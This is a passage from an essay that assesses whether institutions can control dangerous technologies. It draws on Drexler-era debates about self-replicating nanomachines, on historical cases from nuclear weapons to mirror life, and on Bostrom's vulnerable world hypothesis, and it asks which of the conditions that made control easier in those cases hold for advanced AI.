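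The heat would also give early warning. Suppose the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds until the planet reaches 27°C, then slow down to hold it there. They would reach that temperature after converting only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Someone measuring the Earth's temperature would therefore know that something was badly wrong while nearly all the biosphere was intact. Most legislatures could not pass a law in seven months, but a government with a plan and equipment ready could do a great deal.

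Freitas's reassurance depends on the middle column of the table. Drexler believed very efficient chemistry might reduce the waste heat to 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which would let the replicators finish within hours without heating the planet much. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. The global calculation also applies only to an attack on the whole biosphere. An attack on one country's harvest would release far less heat, although satellites might still detect it locally.

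Detection is useful only if defenders can then destroy the replicators. Freitas assumed that the defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. He was more confident that nobody would make such a replicator by accident, because building a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long, deliberate work. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from people who intend harm, which affects how useful each proposed response would be.

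### Giving the technology up

Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) brought these fears to a wide audience. He argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, which take the resources of a state, self-replicating weapons might take only knowledge and cheap equipment, so one extremist could use them. Drexler had suggested "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. Joy doubted that anyone could build the shields in time and feared that they would attack the biosphere themselves. He concluded that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

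The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the danger but thought his remedy was much too broad. He argued that governments could not close nanotechnology down as a central programme, because it grew out of efforts to make things smaller in every branch of industry. A broad ban would also deprive sick people of treatments and leave the dangerous work to terrorists. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only machines that can copy themselves in the wild or that carry their own copying instructions.

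In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds (2003) identified four practical problems with a ban. A narrow definition of nanotechnology would permit nearly all the research that leads to an assembler, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biology. The work is easy to hide, because it needs computers and microscopes that laboratories often build themselves. Officials would have to approve every borderline project, which would delay honest researchers without stopping dishonest ones. Finally, the ban would have to be perfect, because even if it stopped 99.999% of the research, the rest might give a hostile state sole possession of a powerful technology.

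Reynolds overstates the need for a perfect ban, which is a small-scale version of step 3 of the argument. He assumes that a handful of secret projects could succeed on their own. Thousands of laboratories have since worked openly on nanotechnology in the broad sense without producing an assembler, so a few secret ones would probably have needed much longer. An imperfect ban can delay a technology, although in this case the delay would have meant giving up a great deal.

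Hughes's objection is harder to answer. A country that honours a comprehensive ban cannot study defences against a country that breaks it. Freitas and Merkle likewise argue that relinquishment would slow the development of defences. Joy would have to reply that the defences are as dangerous as the weapons, or won't work. Nobody has built the weapons or the defences, so this part of the dispute remains open.

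### Regulators, soldiers and defences

Reynolds compared three futures for nanotechnology. The first was prohibition. In the second, the armed forces would keep the technology secret under something like the US Atomic Energy Act, which can make information classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. He recounted the case of a physicist who had left the nuclear weapons programme and in 1953 asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe for his latest calculations. The physicist no longer had a security clearance, so making them had been illegal. Reynolds expected secrecy to work even worse for nanotechnology, because the knowledge and equipment were already common. Military researchers would also escape the outside scrutiny that catches mistakes, which might make accidents more likely.

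Reynolds favoured the third future, modest regulation alongside open civilian research. His model was early genetic engineering, in which scientists drew up safety guidelines that the US government then adopted for research it funded. Regulators would require laboratories to contain replicators and make them depend on ingredients that don't occur in nature. He relied heavily on the habits of the profession, since colleagues notice bad conduct that inspectors would miss. He also warned against overly strict rules, citing the US workplace safety agency, whose rules on toxic substances were so demanding that it had managed to control only ten substances.

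Reynolds himself raises the main objection to this plan, writing that the real problem is abuse rather than accident. Licences and export controls may stop a careless user, but he concedes that a determined one can get round them. Professional disapproval has even less effect on somebody who wants to do harm.

Hughes intended his transnational agencies to deal with that person. They would inspect laboratories, watch scientific publications for dangerous lines of research, and, as Freitas had suggested, use satellites to look for the heat of escaped replicators. Penalties would range from economic sanctions to military force. The obstacle is political, since Hughes admits that states have refused to open their weapons laboratories to inspection at any time, and nanotechnology laboratories would be smaller and easier to hide. He also thought that the agencies must exist before the threat does,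 which means persuading governments to give up secrecy before anyone has built a replicator.

Kurzweil put more trust in defences that develop alongside the threat. His example was the computer virus, another artificial self-replicator. When viruses appeared, some people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but programmers learned to detect and remove them. He estimated that the damage was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill.

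But programmers learned to stop viruses by studying the ones that had already infected somebody, and the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore a backup, which nobody could do for a forest. Kurzweil's example therefore shows people learning from failures they could repair, and according to step 2, that may not be possible here. Funding is also a problem because, as Hughes points out, private companies have little reason to develop protection against a hypothetical catastrophe, so governments would have to pay for it.

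### Safety through design

Another response was to design safer machines. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, held a workshop in 1999 that drafted guidelines for developers. Reynolds reports that they contain seven principles. The first is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Others discourage designs that could evolve, require error-free copying of a machine's instructions, and recommend that designers limit how far replicators can multiply and make them traceable.

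Freitas and Merkle describe two ways of meeting the first principle. In the "broadcast architecture", the replicator carries no instructions for copying itself and has to receive them from a central transmitter, which an operator can turn off. In the "vitamin architecture", the replicator depends on a special ingredient, a control that Bostrom and Reynolds also suggested. Both are built-in controls of the kind that step 5 requires for AI, and they would work in seconds even if the legislature was slow to act.

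Built-in controls would probably prevent accidents, but a saboteur could build a replicator without them. The guidelines tried to prevent this by restricting the means of development to people who accept the rules. Someone has to enforce that restriction, so built-in controls still need the institutions they were supposed to make unnecessary. This supports the weak reading of step 4, that institutions need help from the technology, more than the strong reading, that institutions are useless.

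Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. It could take place in a "nanofactory", a box of tiny machines fixed in position. The machines could build parts for more factories, so production could still grow exponentially, but they could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. A free-living replicator would be harder to design and less productive, so manufacturers would have no reason to want one. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should ban such replicators.

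This makes Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment much easier to accept, since people would be giving up something of no commercial value. Anyone who wanted a weapon could still try to build a replicator. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about the ordinary weapons that a nanofactory could produce quickly and in great numbers, because these would be easier to make than replicators and more attractive to governments. The nanofactory features that prevent runaway copying would not prevent an arms race. The revised proposal therefore removes much of the support that nanotechnology gave to step 2 but leaves step 3 about as strong as before.

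### The forecasts and what became of them

Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that replicators were at least one decade away and probably more than two. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, thought molecular manufacturing was likely by 2015 and almost certain by 2020. A Foresight Institute post, apparently from 2009, predicted "real AI" in about ten years and "real nanotech" about ten years after that. Its author welcomed that order, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom also preferred, because a well-made AI might help people handle nanotechnology.

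By late 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, a nanofactory or an artificial replicator of the kind Drexler described. Engineers can place atoms precisely, but only on a small scale. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Since 2022 the American company Zyvex Labs has sold a machine that removes selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to draw patterns less than a nanometre wide. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with 11 quantum bits, made by a related method that puts phosphorus atoms in chosen places. These tools make very small things slowly, and none can copy itself.

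Some of the difficulty was apparent in 1986, and chemists later described more of it. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work among individual atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that enzymes work without them. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds was therefore a calculation about a design that nobody knew how to build, though the committee's conclusion is far from proving that such manufacturing is impossible.

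Funding also affected the outcome. In its post, the Foresight Institute complains that funding attracted many people who cared more about the money than about the original vision, and that most research came to focus on near-term applications. If so, funding agencies did steer the technology, though without intending to make it safe. No one can say how much of the delay was due to their choices and how much to chemistry. Either way, competition was supposed to push everyone towards building assemblers, but it mostly led them to develop better coatings, chips and medicines.

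Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, had warned against forecasts of this kind. They accused Joy of "tunnel vision", meaning that he projected a technology's progress in a straight line and ignored the people and organisations around it. In 1940, for example, a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat houses and drive cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about a hundred. Brown and Duguid thought that nanotechnology's forecasters made the same mistake when they assumed that a computer simulation would lead directly to a working device.

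Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology, but in the same essay they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old, and that chatty robots were well beyond what machines could do. ChatGPT appeared 21 years later. Their objection to extrapolating in straight lines is sound, but it gives no way to predict which technologies will stall and which will suddenly work. Brown and Duguid also pointed to the campaigns that had turned consumers against genetically modified crops, but society did little to stop replicators, and no such campaign was needed because nobody had a replicator to sell.

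### The rules that regulators did write

While writers argued about replicators, manufacturers were putting nanomaterials into sunscreens, paints and tyres. Nanomaterials are ordinary substances made into particles so small that they may behave differently in the body. By the time The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* surveyed the field, most people agreed on only one point, that scientists should study how such particles affect health and the environment, with a view to possible regulation.

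The problem of definition, which Reynolds had foreseen for a ban, delayed even this modest work. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that the International Organization for Standardization spent three years on the subject without ratifying a definition of "nanotechnology", and calls the process "glacial". The organisation published its core terms in 2010.

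In October 2011 the European Commission recommended that EU law define a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. It revised the wording in June 2022. The recommended definition is binding only when a law adopts it. Since July 2013, a separate EU cosmetics regulation, passed in 2009, has required companies to notify the Commission of most nanomaterials in their products and to mark nano-ingredients on the label.

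The broader change came through REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which took effect in 2007 with no provisions specific to nanomaterials. The Commission amended the law's technical annexes in December 2018. Since 1 January 2020, companies that register a substance have had to describe its nanoforms and provide safety information on them. This general duty took effect more than fifteen years after Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended, in July 2004, that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.

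The United States took nearly as long and required less. After a voluntary scheme, the EPA proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and issued it in January 2017. From August 2017, companies that made or processed certain nanomaterials had to report once on their volumes, uses and known hazards, but the rule did not require new safety tests.

These dates support the claim that institutions are slow, but not the rest of step 1. Nobody has traced a mass poisoning to engineered nanomaterials, and a manufacturer can withdraw a paint or sunscreen that turns out to be harmful. Fifteen years may have been too long for workers who breathed in particles before anyone had tested them, but regulators could still act after that time.

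The lack of trouble over the past forty years is not evidence that institutions can control replicators. Nobody enforced a ban, Hughes's inspectors never existed, and no developer has had to choose between the Foresight guidelines and a faster design. The lack of trouble does not vindicate Joy either, because he feared what would happen once the machines existed. The case does show that a vivid calculation of how fast a finished technology would spread is a poor guide to when it will arrive, and that regulators took about fifteen years to deal with a new class of chemicals. It is still unknown how regulators would have used the seven months of warning in Freitas's example.

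## How institutions handled other dangerous technologies

Five dangerous technologies are a better test of institutions than replicators because they already work: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists combine from different organisms), ozone-depleting chemicals and human embryo editing. A sixth, mirror life, does not exist yet, and many of the biologists best placed to build it want to prevent it. For each technology, the table gives the date of a warning clear enough to act on, the date of a binding rule, how far people obeyed the rule, and whether they could repair early failures. The warning dates involve some judgement, since somebody had usually worried earlier.

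| Technology | Clear warning | Binding rule | Compliance | Could people repair early failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | June 1945 | March 1970: Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | Most members complied; four states outside the treaty have the weapons | Not for the victims; no large nuclear war has tested the rest |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | March 1975: ban on possession in force | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | The worst known leak stayed local |
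| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | June 1976: US guidelines for federally funded work | Nearly complete | No serious failure is known |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | June 1974 | January 1989: Montreal Protocol in force | Nearly complete | Yes, over many decades |
| Human germline editing | March 2015 | March 2021: criminal ban in China; earlier in much of Europe | One scientist ignored earlier, weaker rules | Not for the children; the harm did not spread |
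| Mirror life | December 2024 | July 2026: US ban on federal funding | Too early to judge | Probably not |

### Nuclear weapons

Five weeks before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned the US government that other countries would soon build the bomb, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for such control to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work and inspect the rest, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither government would act first. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

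Diplomats acted fast enough in this case, producing a detailed plan within a year of the warning and three years before the Soviet test. The plan failed because the US and Soviet governments did not trust each other, so its failure is better evidence for step 3, about competition and weak verification, than for step 1.

Institutions did better at stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, violated the treaty and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before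 joining. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them.

The treaty was only partly responsible. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to choose a frightening number. Several governments gave up their programmes because the United States protected them, or threatened to stop protecting them. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. On the weak reading of step 4, institutions need the technology itself to have features like this that make it easier to control.

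Limits on the largest arsenals have not lasted. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits because he wanted a new agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times'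 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The NPT is still in force, but its members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* blamed the latest failure on a quarrel between the United States and Iran over how the document should describe Iran's conduct and the attacks on its nuclear sites. A government that relies on a treaty to control a technology has to keep renewing it for as long as the technology exists, and the goodwill that produced the treaty may run out much sooner.

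Survivors rebuilt Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody knows whether a society could recover from a war fought with thousands of warheads, so Step 2 seems right about a full-scale nuclear war. After smaller failures over the past eighty years, however, people had time to install hotlines, better sensors and locks on the weapons. In one such failure, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

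### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons but still allowed governments to make and store them. The United States ended its programme in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors.

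The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. Soon after signing, it expanded its secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

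After the Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons, the delay that mattered was in discovering that a member was breaking the ban. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial secrets. The argument has some merit, since the same fermenter can make vaccines one month and weapons the next.

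The Sverdlovsk leak was containable because anthrax rarely passes between people. The same programme worked on smallpox, which spreads easily, and a similar accident with smallpox might have caused an epidemic far beyond the city. The modest number of deaths was therefore partly luck and is weak evidence of how well anyone controlled the work.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people, and they made the concern public after a conference that June. A year later the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. The US National Institutes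 of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, three years after the first warning. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Containment measures included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

Most academic biologists depended on federal grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. The rules did not bind companies, but most followed them. The known violations were small. In 1977, for example, researchers in San Francisco used a carrier molecule before NIH had approved it.

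This is the clearest success that counts against step 1. A profession noticed a possible danger in its own work, paused, and had binding rules in place before any accident. It also steered research early, which the first three steps of the argument barely address. But the case hardly tests step 2. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism of the kind the guidelines covered, and NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. If the danger was always small, even poor rules would have looked successful.

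### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened it repeatedly until it required a phase-out.

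The Montreal Protocol gave governments practical reasons to comply. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support limits once it expected to sell replacements. Independent scientists can also look for violations by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen although production was supposed to have ended, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

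Governments took almost fifteen years after the warning to bring a treaty into force, and the damage that Molina and Rowland had predicted came before the treaty did. The delay was tolerable because the harm was slow and reversible, which is consistent with step 1. Ozone forms again naturally as chlorine slowly leaves the atmosphere, and United Nations scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

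### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change. In March 2015, when rumours spread that a Chinese laboratory had edited embryos, scientists called for a moratorium on using the technique to make babies. Much of Europe had already prohibited the practice under a 1997 convention, but China had only guidelines without clear penalties.

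In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In March 2021 an amendment to China's criminal code took effect that covers the implantation of edited embryos.

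Institutions failed to stop the first violation, but they punished it and closed the legal gap in a little over two years. No further births from edited embryos were confirmed in the next several years, though by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing. The failure cannot be undone for the children, because nobody can remove the changes from all their cells. Legislators could still learn from it because the edited genes can pass only to the children's descendants.

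### Mirror life

Mirror life is the one case in which biologists fear there might be no chance to recover from a first failure. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. Their proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise other molecules largely by shape, so they might not detect it, and natural predators and the enzymes that break down dead matter might not work against it. Such a bacterium would find less food it could use, but the scientists who studied the danger thought a sufficiently robust one could still spread.

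Those scientists published their warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had hoped to build such an organism but changed their minds because of their own analysis. They estimated that the ability to build one was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

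The first binding response took nineteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 28 July as the release date. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work risk losing federal funds for up to five years.

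The policy is fast but narrow. The government acknowledges in another footnote that it would need a new statute to stop all such research, including work that private donors pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and it does not cover most purely computational design of new organisms. It has no authority over laboratories abroad that take no American money. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though experts largely agree on the danger.

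A strategy by the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, rests on reasoning very close to step 2. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and there may be few reliable warning signs, so governments cannot wait and adapt. But RAND reaches a different conclusion from the argument from slow institutions. It recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint and monitoring while there is still time. It is unknown whether this will work, but people have started on a rule years before they need it, which is unusual.

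### What made control easier

Control worked best where a few organisations produced or funded the technology. A few dozen chemical companies made most CFCs, and one agency paid for much of American biology. Control also worked better where violations were easier to detect. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant and chemists can measure CFCs in the air, but a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory, which helped the Soviet Union hide its violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

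How much people lost by complying also mattered. Refrigerator makers could switch to other gases, and Asilomar's biologists mostly had to wait or take precautions. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have doctors screen embryos instead of editing them. Chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without building a living mirror cell. When good substitutes exist, people gain little by breaking the rules. A state that believes it faces invasion gains much more from a nuclear bomb, which may be why North Korea accepted decades of sanctions to get one.

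Most non-nuclear states have honoured the NPT even though a bomb is valuable and has no perfect substitute, so none of these advantages is strictly necessary. A fifth consideration is how many people have to comply. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so a treaty that stops 99% of them solves nearly all of the problem. Restraint by a majority is much less reassuring when one failure is enough, and a single mirror bacterium might be enough for a catastrophe. If thirty laboratories could build one and each independently had a 99% chance of not doing so, there would be a 74% chance that none of them built one. If the figure for each laboratory were 75%, that chance would fall to about 1 in 5,600. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real laboratories influence one another.

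### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI has the first advantage in part. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they rely on even fewer makers of advanced chips. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can copy it, unlike a uranium plant. The activity is also only partly visible. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. The company running it may disclose little more, as METR found when Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from its assessment.

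General AI models have few substitutes. Specialised systems, such as one that only reads X-rays, might replace them for many purposes, but people value general models because one model can do so many jobs, including research on the next model. This also makes the gains from breaking an agreement to limit AI large, at least to companies and governments that expect AI to determine who leads the economy or has the strongest army.

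Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists other features that made it easier for governments or companies to abandon a project on their own, and finds them weak or absent in AI. A project is easy to cancel when it is far from completion, its rewards are uncertain and it produces nothing to sell along the way. It is also easy to cancel if it belongs to a single institution or the public dislikes it. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each intermediate model, and many competing organisations develop the technology.

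The last difference is time, since even the fastest of the six rules took nineteen months. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about 27-fold in nineteen months. The US government could take that long over mirror life because nobody expected to build it for at least a decade.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody could have written the table above if one of these technologies had killed everyone. Some philosophers call this effect an "anthropic shadow", and it makes past survival an unreliable guide to how dangerous a technology was. Suppose one theory gave nuclear weapons a 5% chance of causing human extinction by now, and another gave them a 50% chance. Survival favours the safer theory by 0.95 to 0.50, or almost two to one, if it counts as ordinary evidence, but it favours neither theory if people could never have observed anything else.

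Philosophers disagree about which treatment is right, but in this example the choice changes the odds by less than a factor of two. It would matter much more for a theory on which human survival had been very unlikely. Most of the evidence above does not concern extinction. Historians would have survived to record a nuclear war that killed a hundred million people, and they would also have recorded fifteen more nuclear states or a failed ozone treaty.

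The objection is more serious for mirror life and for the worst fears about advanced AI. If a technology's first failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so such a table could list that technology only as a success or as undecided. The six cases therefore cannot show that institutions are good at preventing that kind of failure, and adding more successes would not change this.

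### Whether the cases suit the conclusion

Six cases is a small sample, and a different six might give a different impression. A pessimist could replace ozone with leaded petrol. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s after several workers died making the additive, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Famous cases are especially likely to mislead, because people remember successful treaties and disasters but forget the many projects that came to nothing.

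Systematic collections of cases are a partial remedy. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and says many need much more analysis. The essay drawn from this work includes atomic aircraft, weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks such lists understate how often people hold back, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and later writers assume those technologies could never have worked.

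Maas may well be right about the missing records, but the list also includes cases that are weak evidence of restraint. He attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to customers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. If engineers dropped a technology because it was worse than the alternatives, they were not exercising restraint.

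The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. Its researchers have investigated three cases, listed in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: cooling the planet through geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They value the forgone benefits of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. For Covid-19 alone, they estimate that forgoing deliberate-infection trials lost a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives.

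These figures count against the idea that people hold back only when the gains are modest. But much of the benefit from geoengineering or faster vaccines would have gone to the public, and ethics boards that delay a trial lose little themselves, whereas AI companies that held back would give up their own revenue. The vaccine case also shows that restraint can kill people, so abandoning a technology is not necessarily a good decision.

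Neither collection can show how often restraint works, because neither counts the dangerous technologies that people built despite warnings. The record for nuclear weapons is the closest to complete. Maas estimates that there have been 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine belong to countries that have the weapons today, so roughly three-quarters ended without a lasting arsenal. This is strong evidence against the view that states always build whatever would make them more powerful. It is weaker evidence about AI, because many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons relied on the protection of another state that had kept them.

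## Whether dangerous technologies can be slowed down

Most governments that started nuclear weapons programmes gave them up, so step 3 needs the narrower claim that competition and weak verification would stop AI developers in particular from slowing down.

### McGinnis's case against a ban

McGinnis considered Joy's call for relinquishment and judged any legal prohibition on AI "certain to be ineffective". He argued that if the United States stopped alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop the technology. A ban would therefore have to be global, but the cases of Iran and North Korea suggested to him that hostile states could not be talked out of nuclear weapons, and he thought AI would be harder to police. Building a nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies and a large industrial plant, whereas researchers might reach strong AI by many routes, some still undiscovered, working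 in a college or even a garage.

McGinnis doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Joy had suggested that scientists swear something like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments would want military research to continue, and that industry would pay well for breaking the oath. He added that even a willing scientist would struggle to keep it, because nobody can tell which discoveries will eventually advance AI. The history of graphics chips supports this last objection. Engineers developed them for video games, and they later turned out to be well suited to neural networks.

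80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that developers of the most capable AI models now need enormous numbers of specialised chips running together in giant data centres. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that fewer than ten people could agree a slowdown between them. Reed quotes him listing the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. They might still want different things, and Irving says the company heads will consider only steps that others take too.

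If researchers find methods that need much less computing power, McGinnis may yet be right that someone could develop advanced AI in a garage. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power to train it.

### What Bostrom's conjecture leaves open

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a more general reason to doubt that people can hold a technology back. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If one laboratory gives up, another will try later, perhaps by a different route.

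The conjecture gives no dates, so it is compatible with the forty years in which nanotechnology has not produced an assembler. If a weapon were delayed by forty years, that could be long enough to develop a defence. The conjecture therefore counts against giving up a technology permanently, but hardly against slowing it down. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

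Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. For example, if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with an electric current, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have protected cities by guarding uranium.

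Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing what nearly everybody condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to cause destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

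| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group uses a destructive technology that is easy to obtain | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | A powerful state gains by using a devastating weapon first | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful | A much worse version of global warming |
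| 0 | Researchers set off a danger they did not know about | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

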